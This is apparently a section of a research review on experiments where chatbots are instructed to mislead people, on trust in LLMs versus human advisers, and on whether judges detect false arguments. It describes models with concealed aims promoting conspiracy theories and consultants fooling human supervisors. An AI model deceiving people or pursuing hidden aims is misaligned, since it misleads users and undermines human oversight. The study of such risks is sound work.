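Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that almost everyone recognised their chatbot as a chatbot without a label. People could not discover its instructions this way, and learning them halved its influence. A company or government that wanted to mislead people through a chatbot would therefore have good reason to keep the chatbot's instructions secret. It could also publish a false statement of its aims, so a disclosure of intent is reliable only if the organisation that writes it is honest.

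A good objection is that most chatbots have no instructions to promote falsehoods, and most users have learned from experience that the answers are usually meant to help. A study in which half the participants use a model instructed to mislead them represents a rare and serious case. We can't infer anything about a typical conversation from its average result, but we can learn how much damage such a system could do before anyone noticed.

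The estimate could be too low or too high even for that case. A system that had given good advice for months might have more influence than a stranger in a single chat. Jones and colleagues found that a good record made people easier to mislead when they had been shown the correct answers. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The participants also chose theories they were unsure about, so firm believers and sceptics might react less.

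### What each design allows

The table sets out what each kind of study can support. The last row covers experiments that give a human and an AI the same neutral label.

| Design | Actual source | Stated source | Deployment situation | Likely bias | Inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People play AI debaters | People | People | AIs known to be AIs | Honesty looks too strong if people lie badly | Whether judges can use the format at all |
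| AI defends an assigned answer | AI | AI, ideally with its true accuracy | AI that picks its own answer and is usually right | A lone adviser looks too harmful | How well people resist this model's false arguments |
| Blind comparison of models | Two AIs | "A" and "B" | A named product | Little for rankings; unknown for reliance | Which answers raters prefer |
| Concealed aim | AI told to mislead | AI, with its aim unstated | AI with a harmful hidden aim | Too high for ordinary use; too low if the AI has earned trust | How far such an AI can move people |
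| Human and AI under one label | A human or an AI | "An advisor" | AI known to be an AI | Either direction, depending on what people guess | What happens when this AI replaces this kind of human, unlabelled |

### "People trust LLMs more than humans"

Jones and colleagues found that people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of rounds and with human advisers in 65%. That experiment, which belongs in the last row of the table, supports the claim that people follow GPT-5 more often than they follow an untrained stranger when neither has a label. This is narrower than the claim above about large language models (LLMs), which could rest on the same finding.

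The result could be quite different with other humans. When skilled human debaters argued for a wrong answer as lone consultants in 2023, they fooled their judges three times as often as GPT-4 did. In debates, judges rated how well they responded to their opponents at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. That AI was much weaker than GPT-5 and those humans were much better at arguing, so the two results don't conflict, and neither is about people or language models in general.

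Costello and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted AI technologies such as ChatGPT. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. These ratings measure trust rather than reliance, but the study had no human adviser for comparison. To support the general claim, researchers would need to label advisers honestly, include several kinds of human adviser, and measure trust and reliance separately.

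### "People cannot tell when an AI misleads them"

The conspiracy experiments seem to support this claim, since people moved about as far towards a theory as away from it. They also thought the model that promoted the theory made stronger arguments, rating them 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84, and found it more informative and less hostile. They rated the two versions as about equally unbiased, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both versions were one-sided.

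Other results from the same experiments suggest that people could partly tell the difference. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. In the last, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points after the model had argued against it. When Claude, Gemini or Grok was instructed to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 10 points. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite the same instructions, it fell by 21 points. Some people may have privately found the theory more plausible without being sure enough to repeat it in public.

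The consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Among judges who started out wrong, 75% changed their minds when the consultant was right, while 51% of those who started out right changed theirs when the consultant was wrong. People were therefore less likely to follow a false argument than a true one, though those who started with the right answer may have known more. False arguments still led about half of the judges who started out right to give up their answer, which is a serious failure for anyone who hopes to use people as supervisors.

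People also do better with help. In debate, an opponent could point out false claims, and participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned to discount a bad adviser once they could see the correct answers. The evidence supports the more limited claim that many people fail to notice when a capable model misleads them if they get no feedback, hear no opposing argument and don't know the model's aim.

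Most of these experiments measured whether people ended up with the wrong belief, not whether they suspected the AI. Someone can distrust an adviser and still find its argument convincing. To test suspicion directly, researchers could truthfully tell participants that half the AI advisers are instructed to mislead, then ask after each conversation whether this adviser was one of them. They would need to report the answers for both kinds of adviser, because participants who accused 60% of the misleading advisers and 55% of the honest ones could hardly tell them apart.
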